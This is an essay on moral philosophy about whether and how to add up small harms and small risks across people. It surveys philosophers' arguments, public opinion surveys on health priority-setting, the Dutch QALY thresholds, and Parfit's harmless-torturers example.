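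Endörfer accepts that we should probably stop activities that kill some people and give others only a lesser benefit. He suggests that perhaps we shouldn't route planes over houses or adopt speed limits that are almost certain to cost lives. He makes an exception for risks so small that we cannot foresee a victim, and he says that harm becomes foreseeable when each of *n* people has roughly a 1/*n* chance of suffering it. He describes this as a probability near one that somebody will be harmed, but for independent risks it is only about 63%. The city's water medicine meets his numerical test exactly, yet it has more than a one in three chance of harming nobody.

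## Do many small risks of death count as small claims?

A headache is a small harm to whoever has it. A one-in-ten-thousand risk of death also seems small, because the person will very probably be fine, but the harm they risk is as grave as any. If limited aggregation treats such a risk like a headache, no number of people facing it can outweigh one person who is certain to die, but enough of them can if it treats the risk as a death that may not happen.

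In *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, Francis (2024) describes a choice that depends on this difference. There is a one-in-ten-thousand chance that eight million New Yorkers will all die together, and a hundred Texans are certain to die. We know all these people by name, and we can either save the Texans or remove the danger to New York. Removing the danger saves 8,000,000/10,000 = 800 lives on average, so under full aggregation we should protect New York.

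We can't apply limited aggregation to small risks of death until we decide when to discount claims for probability. As before, let a claim against certain death have a strength of 100 and a claim against a headache a strength of 0.001. With a threshold of one tenth, a claim needs a strength of at least 10 to be weighed against a claim against certain death.

- If we discount first, each New Yorker's claim has a strength of 100 × 1/10,000 = 0.01, which is far too weak. All eight million claims drop out, and we should save the Texans.
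- If we judge relevance first, we compare death with death, so the New Yorkers' claims count. We then discount them and add them up. They come to 8,000,000 × 0.01 = 80,000, against 10,000 for the Texans, so we should protect New York.

### Separate risks and shared ones

The answer can also depend on whether the risks are independent. In Francis's case, there is a 99.99% chance that nobody in New York dies. If each New Yorker instead faced an independent one-in-ten-thousand risk, close to 800 people would almost certainly die.

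| | All eight million die or none do | Eight million separate risks |
|---|---|---|
| Full aggregation | Protect New York | Protect New York |
| Ex ante view | Save the Texans | Save the Texans |
| Ex post view, in most versions | Save the Texans | Protect New York |
| Francis's view | Protect New York | Protect New York |

Francis argues for protecting New York in two steps. Suppose a lottery will pick exactly 800 of the eight million New Yorkers to die, and we can save either those 800 or Ted, a Californian who is otherwise certain to die. On the ex ante view, we should save Ted, because each New Yorker's risk is too small to count against his death. Francis thinks this is surely false. By the same reasoning, we should save Ted's left hand rather than the lives of a trillion people picked at random from a quintillion. So each New Yorker's small risk must be relevant to a certain death.

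The second step relies on a principle that Francis draws from the separateness of persons. Whether a person's claim counts, and how strong it is, can't depend on how many others have the same claim or on whether we can help them all at once. If a New Yorker's claim counts when 800 people are sure to die, it must also count when that New Yorker is the only one at risk, and when all eight million will live or die together, because their own prospects are the same in each case.

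A defender of the ex post view will say that it does matter whether there is sure to be a victim. Francis asks who would then have the strong claim. Suppose ninety-nine million people each hold one of a hundred million lottery tickets, and whoever holds the drawn ticket dies. We can either stop the lottery or save ninety-nine million other people from broken fingers. On the ex post view we must stop the lottery, because there is a 99% chance that someone will die. If Bill were the only ticket holder, we could prevent the broken fingers instead, just as we may drive someone with a broken finger to hospital despite the slight danger to pedestrians. Adding the other ticket holders doesn't increase Bill's risk, and none of them faces a larger risk than he does.

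This is a strong argument against anyone whose reason for rejecting full aggregation is that nobody suffers the sum. Someone who simply finds it intolerable to trade a life for broken fingers can answer that the victim will be a real person, even if nobody ran a large risk beforehand. Francis accepts that such a person could consistently give up the principle, but they would then need another explanation of why small claims don't add up.

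### Three kinds of strength

Francis's conclusions may look inconsistent. A tiny risk of death is strong enough to count against a certain death, but too weak to stop broken fingers from counting against it. Francis reconciles them by distinguishing three senses in which a claim can be strong:

- *Aggregative strength* is how much the claim adds to the total if it counts.
- *Relevance-retaining strength* is its ability to go on counting when it competes with a stronger claim.
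- *Irrelevance-making strength* is its ability to stop weaker claims from counting.

Earlier theories use one number for all three. On Francis's view, the first and third depend on the person's expected loss, while the second depends on the worst that could happen to them. If each person faces a single possible harm of size *h* with probability *p*, and *t* is the threshold, we can write the rule as follows:

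A claim counts if *h* ≥ *t* × (the largest value of *p* × *h* among the competing claims)

Score = Σ *p* × *h*, over all the claims that the option satisfies and that count

A New Yorker's claim still counts against a Texan's because the possible harm is death. But the New Yorker's claim adds only 0.01 to the total and excludes only claims weaker than 0.001, so even a claim to avoid a headache can count against it.

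As a result, migraines can sometimes outweigh a death. Suppose one Californian, chosen at random, will be killed unless we let everyone in Texas have a migraine. No Californian runs a large enough risk to make the migraines irrelevant, so if there are enough Texans, we should spare them the migraines. If we knew which Californian would die, no number of migraines could outweigh the death. Joe Horton finds this combination of answers bizarre.

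Francis replies that no individual Californian has a powerful complaint, and that we already react differently to these two kinds of death. In-flight entertainment systems make up roughly 0.003% to 0.01% of the world economy. Air pollution killed about 3.3 million people in 2015, by one estimate, so if pollution is proportional to economic activity, making these systems kills between 100 and 330 people a year. It is far from obvious that we should stop making them. If manufacturing them leaked a chemical that was sure to kill several known people with a rare allergy, the case for stopping would seem much stronger. This contrast is real, but it may instead arise because nobody can trace a death from air pollution to a screen on a plane, and few passengers have ever thought about the connection.

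Mixed claims cause more trouble. Imagine a billion people with headaches, each of which has a one-in-a-trillion chance of proving fatal. The worst that could happen to each sufferer is death, so on the rule as stated their claims all count against one person's certain death. Their claims add up to slightly over a million, compared with 100 for the one person, so on this rule we should let that person die. A defender could avoid this by treating each sufferer's headache and risk of death as separate claims. The headaches would then not count against the death, and the risks of death would add up to only 0.1.

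### One headache at a time

We often expose people to slight risks of death for their own benefit, for instance by driving them to the airport or serving them raw fish. Dougherty (2013), in *Aggregation, Beneficence and Chance*, argues that we can't consistently accept such risks and also hold that no number of headaches is worth a life.

In his example, someone has swallowed poison and will have a headache and then die. You can bring one of two antidotes. The reliable one is certain to save the patient's life but does nothing for the headache. The chancy one cures both, except for a one-in-a-billion chance that it does nothing at all. Dougherty's argument runs roughly like this:

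1. You may bring the chancy antidote to one patient.
2. If you may bring it to one, you may bring it to any number of patients in turn, since treating one doesn't affect the risk to the next.
3. If you treat enough patients, it is almost certain that about one in every billion will die and that the rest will lose their headaches.
4. If it is wrong to bring about a result, it is also wrong to make that result almost certain.
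5. So you may cure 999,999,999 people's headaches rather than save one other person's life.

Norcross made a similar argument in 1998. He claimed that one death is better than exposing five million people to a one-in-a-million risk of death each, because five of them would die on average and there is less than a 1% chance that none would. He also claimed that it is better for five million people to run this risk than for each to have a headache for a day, since it makes sense to risk driving to a pharmacy for a painkiller. It follows that one death is better than five million headaches. Many opponents of aggregation will reject the way this argument ranks outcomes and chains the rankings together. Dougherty's version avoids this objection because it concerns only what we may do. Dougherty also does not say which of the two convictions we should give up.

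One could deny the second step. Parfit thought that we can usually ignore a very small chance, but not when we take it a very large number of times. Dougherty compares this to worrying that you have left the gas on. Whether you should go back and check on Tuesday depends on Tuesday's risk, not on how often you have failed to check before. Risks that build up are different, as when each extra child in a lifeboat doubles the chance that the boat will sink. This argument is convincing if you meet the patients one by one, but less so if you are choosing a policy for several billion patients, because you know when you choose it that the policy will almost certainly kill someone.

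Another reply is that everyday risks reflect only our ignorance, because whether the car will crash is already settled. Dougherty answers that even if this makes the drive permissible, we would still be to blame for taking it if running an objective risk of the same size would be wrong.

The ex ante view supports a third reply, which denies the fourth step. A particular person whom we let die to cure other people's headaches has a complaint, but each patient who receives the chancy antidote has accepted a good gamble, or would have reason to. Dougherty tests this with a roulette wheel that distributes medicine to a billion poisoned people. We can make either a billion doses of a medicine that saves lives but leaves the headaches, or one dose fewer of a medicine that also cures them. The second option gives everybody better prospects, but Dougherty thinks we may not choose it, so anyone who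 relies on the ex ante view has to disagree with him.

He admits that intuitions about such numbers may be unreliable, since imagining a million people seems much the same to him as imagining a billion. But if we instead distrust our tolerance of tiny risks, we have to give up ordinary things like lifts to the airport, sushi and kisses.

### How much risk must a person bear?

Lazar, in *Limited Aggregation and Risk*, tries to extend limited aggregation to risk without these results. He sets four requirements.

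1. When the harms are similar, many small risks can outweigh a larger risk to one person.
2. When one person runs a high risk of death, no number of headaches can outweigh it.
3. When one person's risk of death is low enough, headaches can outweigh it.
4. We may sometimes begin a long series of choices of the third kind, even though somebody will very probably die along the way.

The obvious method, applying limited aggregation to each possible outcome and then taking the average, fails the second requirement. In Lazar's example, Xavier has a 99% chance of dying without treatment, and there is a 10% chance that a billion other people will get a headache. Let saving Xavier be worth a million and curing each headache be worth one. Treating Xavier is then worth 990,000 on average. There is a one in a thousand chance that Xavier was never in danger and the others do get headaches. In that case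 no life is at stake, so the headaches count and curing them is worth a billion. Treating the others is therefore worth a million on average, which is more than treating Xavier is worth.

Lazar instead asks how much risk a person would be morally required to bear to prevent what might happen to the others. Nobody has to accept a 90% risk of death to prevent headaches, however many there are, so a person who faces that risk keeps a claim that the headaches can't outweigh. But Lazar thinks a person plausibly has to accept a one-in-ten-thousand risk of death to prevent nine million headaches. Someone who faces only that risk therefore has no claim against so many headaches, so we may prevent the headaches.

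Lazar makes a further adjustment for similar harms. Suppose Xavier has an even chance of dying, while ten million others each run a one-in-a-million risk of death. Xavier needn't give up his own protection to prevent ten deaths, so he has a claim. But the others' ten expected deaths outweigh his half of an expected death, so on Lazar's preferred rule they defeat his claim and we should help the others. For the same reason, the rule favours protecting New York over saving the Texans.

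Unlike Voorhoeve, Lazar lets the total on the other side help determine whether a person has a claim at all. He argues that how much risk you must take to rescue people depends on how many of them there are. This is plausible, but it gives up the strictly individual comparisons that Francis regards as the main reason for limiting aggregation.

Both authors nevertheless accept that enough headaches can outweigh the death of one unknown person in a billion. For readers who can't accept this, Lazar offers an ex post version of his theory, which fails the fourth requirement. Readers who adopt it would have to explain why we may begin a long series of small risks but may not impose the same overall risk in a single act. Lazar thinks such an explanation is possible but far-fetched.

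### Claims from the far future

How we treat small risks matters a great deal for longtermism, the view that we often have most reason to improve the prospects of people in the very distant future. According to one estimate that longtermists call very conservative, we can expect at least a hundred trillion future people, so even a tiny improvement in each person's prospects adds up to an enormous amount of good. Curran (2025), in *Longtermism and aggregation*, argues that this reasoning depends on adding up claims that opponents of full aggregation should regard as very weak.

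In her example, a philanthropist called Arthur can either treat ten patients who will otherwise die or fund research on AI security. A hundred million people each face a one-in-a-million risk of dying in an AI-related catastrophe, and Arthur's donation would halve that risk. The research would save fifty lives on average. But it would reduce each person's risk by only five in ten million, so on the ex ante view each claim has a strength of 0.00005, a twentieth of the strength of a claim to avoid a headache.

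Curran argues that such claims also fail Voorhoeve's test of relevance. Suppose Harry sees a child choking on the far side of a fairly dangerous road. He must cross to help, although there is a very small chance that a car will kill him. On Voorhoeve's test, if Harry may not put avoiding this small risk ahead of helping the child, his risk is irrelevant to the child's much larger one.

Curran agrees that the ex post view could favour the research if each of the hundred million people ran a separate risk. Arthur could then tell the ten patients that he expected to save about fifty others. But a catastrophe kills either everyone exposed to it or nobody, so there is no outcome in which fifty people die. The donation will almost certainly make no difference to whether anyone lives. There are a hundred million possible complaints of death, but we have to discount each by the tiny change that Arthur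 makes to its probability. He should therefore treat the patients on either view.

Curran assumes for the sake of argument that future people can have claims just as we do. These claims are weak because we have little reliable control over the far future. Her argument doesn't apply to the few actions that would very probably help future people, such as leaving them money in trust.

One could object that we should judge a claim's relevance before discounting it for low probability, as Francis does. Curran replies with the example of a new flight path over an island with one inhabitant. If we ignored the low probability that a plane will fall on him when judging relevance, his claim to life would make the passengers' convenience irrelevant, and we could never open the route. But this follows only if a claim that remains relevant alongside stronger claims can also make weaker ones irrelevant.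 In Francis's theory, a claim can do the first without the second, so the islander's claim counts without excluding the passengers'.

Francis has to give up Voorhoeve's test, because Harry must cross the road. Under a possible replacement, a claim is irrelevant only if it would be disrespectful to cite it as a reason for not saving someone. It seems disrespectful to tell the Texans that we let them die to prevent headaches, but not to tell them that we did so because millions of others might have died.

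Curran's argument in *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People* also applies to ordinary disaster prevention. In Curran's example, a volcano has a 0.05% chance of erupting and killing all ten million inhabitants of a city. We can pay either for engineering work that removes the danger or for treatment that will save one patient, Donald. The engineering would save 5,000 lives on average, but contractualism favours treating Donald on both the ex ante and the ex post view. Curran admits that this is hard to accept.

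She suggests that an ex post contractualist could assess a whole programme of disaster prevention instead of each project. If a government protected 6,000 such cities, there would be about a 95% chance that at least one of the volcanoes would have erupted. The government could then expect to save a city, although it would have to pass over 6,000 patients like Donald. Curran objects that if a programme had only a 70% chance of saving anyone, each complaint in its favour would still be weaker than a complaint of certain death. Curran also objects that governments could justify a useless project by adding it to a programme that works.

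### Benefits to nobody in particular

The main reply to the ex ante part of Curran's argument is that it discounts benefits merely because nobody knows who will receive them. Francis's lottery illustrates the problem. If a policy is sure to save 800 people, it seems wrong to treat it as worth less than saving one man just because we don't know which 800 it will save.

*If contractualism, then AMF*, a post by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, shows how far such discounting can go. It applies the ex ante view to charity and concludes that the view generally favours distributing malaria nets over preventing human extinction. In one of its examples, we can remove either Amy's 50% risk of death or a 1% risk from each of 200 other people. On the ex ante view, we should help Amy, although this would save half a life on average and helping the others would save two.

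Rethink Priorities discounts the claims of future people further because any particular one of them is so unlikely to exist. A man produces about two trillion sperm in his lifetime and a woman has some 350,000 eggs, so even with the parents fixed, any given child is very unlikely to be born. But unless humanity dies out, somebody will almost certainly be born. Even if a policy were certain to protect everyone alive in five hundred years from a painful disease, this reasoning would give each of them almost no claim to that protection. The malaria charity faces a milder form of this problem. Its donors don't know which children the nets will save, and as the post concedes, each child's risk may fall only slightly.

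The reply is much weaker against Curran's case of a shared catastrophe, because the research in that case probably helps nobody. A defender of limited aggregation who favours the research also needs Francis's second step, that a person's claim is the same whether the risks are separate or shared. Without that step, the case for the research depends on how much we can reduce the danger. Rethink Priorities accepts that work against extinction from AI would clearly come first, even on the ex ante view, if the threat to people now alive were high enough and we could reduce it enough.

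## Do most people refuse to add up small losses, and does any government?

Defenders of limited aggregation often appeal to common sense but have seldom cited evidence of what most people think. Luptakova and Voorhoeve (2023) tested whether most people favour limited aggregation, using a sample broadly representative of the UK population. They recruited 446 people online and kept 389, after excluding four faulty responses and 53 people who did not rank three illnesses in the intended order of severity.

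The mildest illness was a fungal infection that discolours the toenails and itches slightly. The second was paraplegia, and the third was an autoimmune disorder that kills people about thirty months after the first symptoms. Respondents had to advise the director of a health system who could fund only one of two programmes. The programmes cost the same and each offered a complete cure, but patients in the unfunded programme would go untreated.

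Each respondent compared the fatal disorder with the nail infection, and then with paraplegia. At first, each programme would cure 100 people. Anyone who chose to cure the fatal disorder was then asked how many people the other programme would have to cure to deserve equal priority. They could give a number, say that there was some number but they didn't know it, or say that no number was large enough.

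| Pattern of answers | View it fits | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Enough nail infections outweigh the deaths, and so do enough paraplegias | Full aggregation | 12% |
| No number of nail infections does, but enough paraplegias do | Limited aggregation | 33% |
| No number of either does | Absolute priority for the worst off | 12% |
| Any other pattern | None of these | 44% |

Pairwise comparison fits the third pattern equally well. Among people whose answers fit any of these views, limited aggregation was clearly the most common. But refusing to add up trivial harms was much more common than limited aggregation. Overall, 71% said that no number of nail infections could outweigh the deaths, while only 13% said this about paraplegia.

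The 44% in the last row are there almost entirely because they didn't always put the fatal disorder first when each programme would cure 100 people. Most of them gave the two programmes equal priority. Only 6% of all respondents did this when the alternative was the nail infection, but 39% did when it was paraplegia. The table allows for people who rated paraplegia and the fatal disorder within ten points on a 100-point scale, since they may have seen little difference between them. Without this allowance, limited aggregation drops to 25% and full aggregation to 10%.

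Luptakova and Voorhoeve had not expected so many people to reject priority for the more severe illness. They suggest that some respondents may reason like Taurek, who held that if you may spare yourself paraplegia rather than save a stranger's life, a bystander may help either group. But few people seem to accept the rest of Taurek's position, and *Playing with Trolleys* reports that respondents reject his claim about numbers.

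The question about severity may also have misled people, because it was about how difficult each illness is to live with, not how bad it is to die from. One respondent chose to cure paraplegia because the people with the fatal disease would not suffer indefinitely. Wording also affected answers in American surveys by Damschroder and colleagues (2007), where 43% gave equal priority to illnesses of different severity when asked which group would benefit more, but only 12% did so when reminded that the other group would go untreated.

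### Four earlier surveys

In *Balancing small against large burdens*, Voorhoeve (2018) reviewed four earlier studies and judged the evidence to be "of surprisingly low quality". He discusses the work of Damschroder and colleagues and surveys by Ubel and colleagues (1996), Pinto-Prades and Lopez-Nicolas (1998), and Cowell, Fleurbaey and Tungodden (2015).

| Survey | Respondents | What they compared | Share fitting limited aggregation |
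|---|---|---|---|
| Ubel and colleagues | 42 university students | Ten lives with cysts on the hand, or with benign tumours that cause severe headaches | 35.7% |
| Pinto-Prades and Lopez-Nicolas | 83 Spanish students | The lives of ten newborns with lesser conditions in, for example, 100,000 people | Unknown, but above zero |
| Damschroder and colleagues | 827 people chosen to represent the US population | Ten cases of quadriplegia with paralysis of one foot, or with paraplegia | 19.5% |
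| Cowell, Fleurbaey and Tungodden | 642 British and Norwegian students | A large income gain for one poor person with a loss of £1 for every rich person | 33.0% |

Ubel and colleagues asked how many cures would "equal the benefit" of saving ten lives. Someone can think that curing enough cysts would do more good than saving ten lives, and still think it wrong to let ten people die in order to cure them. The survey may therefore understate how many people would always choose to save the lives.

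Pinto-Prades and Lopez-Nicolas asked which programme people would prefer, which is closer to the right question, but they published only the majority answers. Most students would save the newborns rather than relieve moderate pain in a great many people, and most would relieve more serious conditions rather than save the newborns. Some students must have given both answers, but we can't tell how many. The example of 100,000 people may also have suggested an upper limit, and some people think a newborn has a weaker claim to life than a young adult.

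The survey by Damschroder and colleagues had the best sample, but its mildest harm, a paralysed foot, is still serious. In it, 40% of people would always cure the ten quadriplegics rather than up to a million paralysed feet, but only 7% would always cure them rather than up to a million cases of paraplegia. Of the people who still chose the quadriplegics at a million, 59% said that no number of people in the world would change their minds. Voorhoeve multiplies the 40% and the 7% by this 59% and subtracts the second result from the first to get 19.5%. He treats this as a minimum, because more people would presumably refuse to add up something as slight as a cyst.

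The income survey's results could be wrong in either direction. Losing £1 may make no difference to a rich person, so some respondents may have thought there was nothing to add up. Others may have objected to taking money from one person to give it to another.

### The same illnesses, asked about differently

In *Partial Aggregation*, Kneer and Viehoff report three newer experiments, all with American respondents. The first reused the illnesses from the survey by Ubel and colleagues but asked what a hospital manager should do. Of the 127 people recruited, 77 remained after attention and comprehension checks.

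| Share saying that no number outweighs ten lives | Ubel and colleagues | Kneer and Viehoff |
|---|---|---|
| Cysts on the hand | 40.5% | 94% |
| Benign tumours causing severe headaches | 4.8% | 68% |

The samples are small and were recruited in different ways, but the gap is too large to ignore. Part of it probably comes from asking what someone should do rather than what would bring the same benefit. Respondents could also tick an answer saying the manager should always save the lives, which may have been easier than thinking of a number.

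Kneer and Viehoff classify 58% of their respondents as partial aggregators, 39% as people who never aggregate and 3% as full aggregators. The first group includes everyone who answered "no number" in some but not all of six comparisons, even if they did not do so where the difference in severity was greatest. Even for damaged knees and tumours, which respondents rated closest in severity, 56% said that no number of the milder condition could outweigh ten cases of the worse one. This looks more like pairwise comparison, or a general reluctance to give any number, than a belief that small harms are irrelevant to large ones.

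The second experiment tested Kamm's intuition that a sore throat shouldn't decide which of two people lives. Two women have fatal snake bites, and there is one dose of antidote. One woman's husband also has a headache, which the rescuer can cure only if she goes to that couple. When the headache was mild and would last half an hour, 55% of respondents said the rescuer should toss a coin. When the husband would otherwise have a mild headache about once a week for the rest of his life, only 22% chose the coin, and 67% would save his wife and cure him. These results give Kamm some support against theories that let any leftover claim settle a tie, although 55% is a much smaller majority than the 94% who refused to add up cysts.

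There is less evidence from outside Europe and the United States. *Eliciting Distributive Preferences in Health Care Resource Allocation*, a study of the general public in China, found that people preferred to spread small health benefits over many patients, but preferred to concentrate benefits on a few once the benefit to each patient passed about 4.6 years. That fits a special concern for large individual gains, but it doesn't show that people think no number of small gains could outweigh a large one.

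### A mistake about numbers, or sympathy?

If many people do refuse to add up small harms and weigh them against a life, it may be because they are bad at thinking about large numbers. The psychologists Paul Slovic and Daniel Västfjäll suggest that saving 88 people hardly feels better than saving 87. They regard this feeling as a mistake, because the eighty-eighth life is worth as much as the first.

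Voorhoeve points out that this explanation works only if the total felt value of cures approaches a ceiling, which must be lower than the value of ten lives for cysts and higher for tumours. If each cured cyst felt less valuable than the last but the total kept growing without limit, enough cysts would still outweigh ten lives. Research on how we perceive numbers doesn't support such a ceiling. Our untrained sense of number is roughly logarithmic, so each tenfold increase feels about the same size, and there is no upper limit. This sense also changes with education. Kindergarten children place 3 halfway between 0 and 10 on a line, while fourth-graders place it about where it belongs. It is also unknown whether we value lives the way we place numbers on a line.

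There is other evidence that people struggle with scale. IDinsight's *Measuring people's preferences as a case study in shifting power* describes 2025 pilots in Kenya and India in which researchers gave respondents time to think and checked that they understood the questions. The respondents' answers were no more consistent about scale than those in a 2019 survey, and many still put saving lives above even large amounts of cash.

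Voorhoeve's alternative explanation would justify people's refusal to add up small losses. He suggests that they may already be using the test of sympathy behind his threshold, in which they consider one person's point of view at a time. A cyst fails that test when weighed against a stranger's life, but a painful tumour passes it, so people add up only the tumours.

He proposes two ways to test the explanations against each other. One is to look for circular choices, which his rule allows, as in the chain from one death to countless headaches. A person whose feelings have a ceiling can't choose in circles, because each programme would have the same felt value whatever it competed with. Kneer and Viehoff asked about every pair of their four illnesses, but always with ten patients on the more serious side. Their results can't show which explanation is right, because even with ceilings, cysts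 could outweigh ten tumours but not the larger number of tumours needed to outweigh ten lives.

The other test is whether people's views about adding up harms match their views about what they must sacrifice to save someone. In Kneer and Viehoff's third experiment, 66% of 138 people said that no number of saved fingers would justify letting one more patient die each quarter. Everyone then stated the worst injury they would be morally required to accept to rescue a man from a burning building. If Voorhoeve is right, people who refuse to add up fingers should think they would have to lose a finger to save him. But 41% of them said they would only have to accept a less serious injury.

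Kneer and Viehoff conclude that the data don't clearly support his explanation. The data do give it a little support. Among people willing to add up fingers, 60% thought they could keep their own, and the difference from 41% is statistically significant and in the direction Voorhoeve predicts. A finer comparison using the whole scale of injuries found only a weak correlation of 0.16, just short of significance. Some of those willing to add up fingers may also have been full aggregators, to whom his explanation doesn't apply.

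### What a majority can settle

Many moral philosophers test principles against considered judgements about cases and revise either when they conflict. It matters to these philosophers whether other people share those judgements. If only philosophers refused to add up headaches, we might suspect that their theories had shaped their intuitions.

Widespread agreement removes that suspicion, but most people could still be making the same mistake. The British survey took about six minutes, and none of these surveys showed people the contradictions that limited aggregation runs into. Someone who ticks "no number" might change their mind on learning that this answer conflicts with their other beliefs. *Public values and plurality in health priority setting* observes that surveys of this kind generally take people's values as given and don't examine the reasons behind them. Even a perfect match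 in the finger experiment could not have proved Voorhoeve's theory, which is about what people are allowed to keep for themselves, not what they think they are allowed to keep.

Public opinion bears more directly on policy, because health authorities spend public money on the public's behalf. Luptakova and Voorhoeve think their results cast doubt on the legitimacy of relying on full aggregation, which only about one respondent in eight supported. But only one in three supported limited aggregation, so an authority that adopted it would also be imposing a minority view.

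### Norwegian weights and Dutch limits

In 1990, officials in the US state of Oregon ordered treatments for its public health programme for the poor by their cost per quality-adjusted life year (QALY), a year of life in full health or the equivalent. Capping teeth ranked above surgery for otherwise fatal appendicitis. The public was outraged, and the state withdrew the ranking.

The usual diagnosis is that Oregon should have given more weight to the severely ill. A Norwegian government committee proposed counting a QALY three times as much for someone with a large health burden as for someone with a small one. This is still full aggregation. Luptakova and Voorhoeve imagine an ailment from which each sufferer loses a thousandth of a QALY a year from the age of 20 to 80. Without weights, a thousand cases count as much as the death of a 20-year-old who would otherwise have lived in good health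 to 80. With the Norwegian weights, it takes three thousand cases.

The Dutch approach also gives severe illness more weight, but it has a lower cut-off. In 2018 Voorhoeve described a government plan, not yet in force, to stop paying for the treatment of very small health burdens, however cheap it was. The plan exempted treatments that save money in the long run, prevent greater harm, or would be too much trouble to remove from coverage. In 2023 Luptakova and Voorhoeve described the rules of the Dutch health-care institute, which advises on what basic insurance should cover, as a form of limited aggregation. The institute sets a maximum acceptable price per QALY that depends on how much health the illness takes away, and its rules do not allow money that could save lives to be spent on burdens below 0.1 QALY a year.

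| Burden of illness | Maximum price per QALY gained |
|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | None set |
| 0.1 to 0.4 | €20,000 |
| 0.41 to 0.7 | €50,000 |
| 0.71 to 1.0 | €80,000 |

Suppose we use these limits to compare a death at 20 with a lifelong ailment. Saving the 20-year-old gains 60 QALYs, worth up to €4.8 million. Curing an ailment with a burden of exactly 0.1 gains six QALYs over the same period, worth up to €120,000, so forty such cures are worth as much as saving the life. If the burden is 0.09, no number of cures is worth as much. The 0.1 threshold is also fixed, so a mild ailment falls below it even when the money would otherwise go to treating one that is only slightly worse. Voorhoeve supports limited aggregation but would set the threshold differently, and in many cases much lower.

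The Dutch limits are now under review. The three highest burden bands and their prices appear unchanged in MAUG's *Naar maatschappelijk aanvaardbare prijzen voor dure medicijnen* (2025), a report on expensive medicines by three Dutch public bodies, including the institute. In *MAUG-advies*, a briefing for the Dutch parliament, Timmers (2026) shows the table still starting at 0.1 and says the institute expects to finish a new framework in January 2027. None of the six principles proposed for it deals with very small burdens. The public bodies also consulted a forum of 24 citizens, who broadly approved of the institute's approach, but they discussed rare diseases, cancer and chronic conditions, not toenail infections.

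## Do the tiny effects of many acts add up to a serious loss for one person?

A health authority deciding whether to treat a chronic illness adds up everything a patient will lose over the years. Almost nobody objects to this, because the same patient bears the whole loss. The dispute about aggregation is over adding up losses across different people. When many separate acts each cause one person a small loss, that person's total loss can be serious, but it is easy to mistake it for a lot of trivial losses.

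Suppose that an act saves whoever performs it an hour and costs each of a million people one minute. If 100,000 people each perform it once, each of the million loses 100,000 minutes, or about 69 days. A single act costs the population nearly two years in total, but opponents of aggregation can deny that this total matters, because it combines different people's losses. They can't dismiss the 69 days in the same way, because each person loses that much time individually.

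Scanlon uses the term "intrapersonal aggregation" for adding up the effects of many acts on one person. He quotes Parfit's remark that an act of pollution may seem not to matter if other people each lose less than ten cents, or less than a minute of life. At ten cents an act, 100,000 acts cost each person $10,000.

Time and money add up simply, but other effects may not. A pollutant can be harmless until enough of it has built up, and most of Temkin's audiences would not accept that any number of mosquito bites could outweigh two years of torture, even within one life. They could still agree that more bites mean more discomfort for the person bitten.

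### The harmless torturers

In *What We Together Do*, an unfinished draft, Parfit (1988) returns to an example he had published four years earlier. A thousand torturers each have one victim. Each torturer turns a switch a thousand times. The victim can't feel the difference any one turn makes, but the thousand turns together cause severe pain. Then the torturers change their method, and each presses a button that turns each victim's switch once. The victims suffer as much as before, but no torturer makes anyone's pain noticeably worse.

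If imperceptible effects could never make an act wrong, none of the torturers would now be doing anything wrong. Parfit thinks this is absurd. He concludes that it is a mistake to ignore small or imperceptible effects when an act has them on a great many people. If we made the same mistake about helping people, we would think we need not help. Suppose many wounded men are lying in the desert in terrible thirst, and an equal number of us each have a pint of water. We can pour our pints into a cart that will share the water equally among the men. Each pint gives each man only an extra drop, but if we all contribute, each man gets a pint.

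Parfit's preferred explanation is that each torturer adds a little to every victim's pain, and that these additions come to a great deal of suffering. This assumes that pain can get worse without the sufferer noticing, which he believes. It also requires adding up what one torturer does to a thousand different people, which opponents of aggregation reject. A torturer who would lose a day's pay by refusing to press the button may have more at stake than any one victim has in a single turn of the switch. To condemn him without adding across people, we have to consider what all the torturers together do to one victim.

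Parfit's earlier work allowed for an explanation of this sort, in which each torturer acts wrongly because he belongs to a group that together inflicts great suffering. By 1988 he thought we never need it. He imagines that a torturer's nephew visits on a holiday, when nobody else is at work, and is invited to try the machine. A flash of lightning has already half primed it, so pressing the button has the same effect as on an ordinary day. Parfit thinks the nephew would be acting wrongly, and can't see why it should matter whether other people or the lightning caused the rest of the pain.

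One answer is that other people, unlike lightning, can follow a principle. A victim of a thousand torturers can demand that they all stop, which would spare the victim all the harm. The nephew's victims can demand only that he not hurt them for fun, which is a good but different objection.

Parfit still sees a practical use for thinking about groups. A Los Angeles driver who doesn't repair their car's exhaust may find it hard to care about an imperceptible effect on each of millions of people. Remembering that the city's drivers together do great harm may help. He thinks it is even better to imagine the whole effect of one's own act falling on a single person.

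### Acts that seem to make no difference

In the example of the lost minutes, every act makes a difference to everyone, but often this is much less clear. Nefsky (2023), in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, discusses cases where people could prevent serious harm if enough of them chose differently, but no single choice seems to matter. For example, if climate change will be just as harmful whether or not you drive to work today, it is unclear what reason you have to take the bus.

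Consequentialists usually reply by appealing to expected effects. Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, gives the example of a butcher who orders another crate of 25 chickens for every 25 he sells. Most purchases change nothing. But a customer who doesn't know how many others will buy a chicken has a one in 25 chance of causing an order for 25 more, which comes to one chicken on average. The crate's size doesn't affect this average, because a larger crate makes a purchase less likely to trigger an order but makes the order proportionally bigger.

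Kagan argues that the torture machine must have such thresholds too. The victim says that nothing hurts when no switches are on and that it hurts terribly when all thousand are. If no switch made a felt difference, the victim would give the same answer at every step and would still say at the end that nothing hurts. So at least one switch must make a felt difference, and anyone who turns a switch risks turning that one. Others think that a large increase in the current can make the pain worse even if no small increase does. The victim might hesitate, or answer differently on different days, but then each switch presumably makes the victim a little more likely to say that it hurts, which is also a difference.

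Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, argues that the appeal to expected effects fails. According to *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020), one of his reasons is that supply chains contain buffers, so someone who knows about them can be confident that a purchase is nowhere near a threshold. If buying a chicken has only a one in a thousand chance of leading to an order for 25 more, the expected effect drops from one chicken to a fortieth of one. Kagan accepts that such knowledge matters. If you knew that the butcher would sell exactly 66 other chickens, yours would be the 67th and would change nothing, so a consequentialist would have no objection to the purchase itself.

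Expected effects are also of limited use to anyone who doesn't add up losses across people, because a small chance of making each victim's pain noticeably worse still gives each victim only a small claim against the person at the switch.

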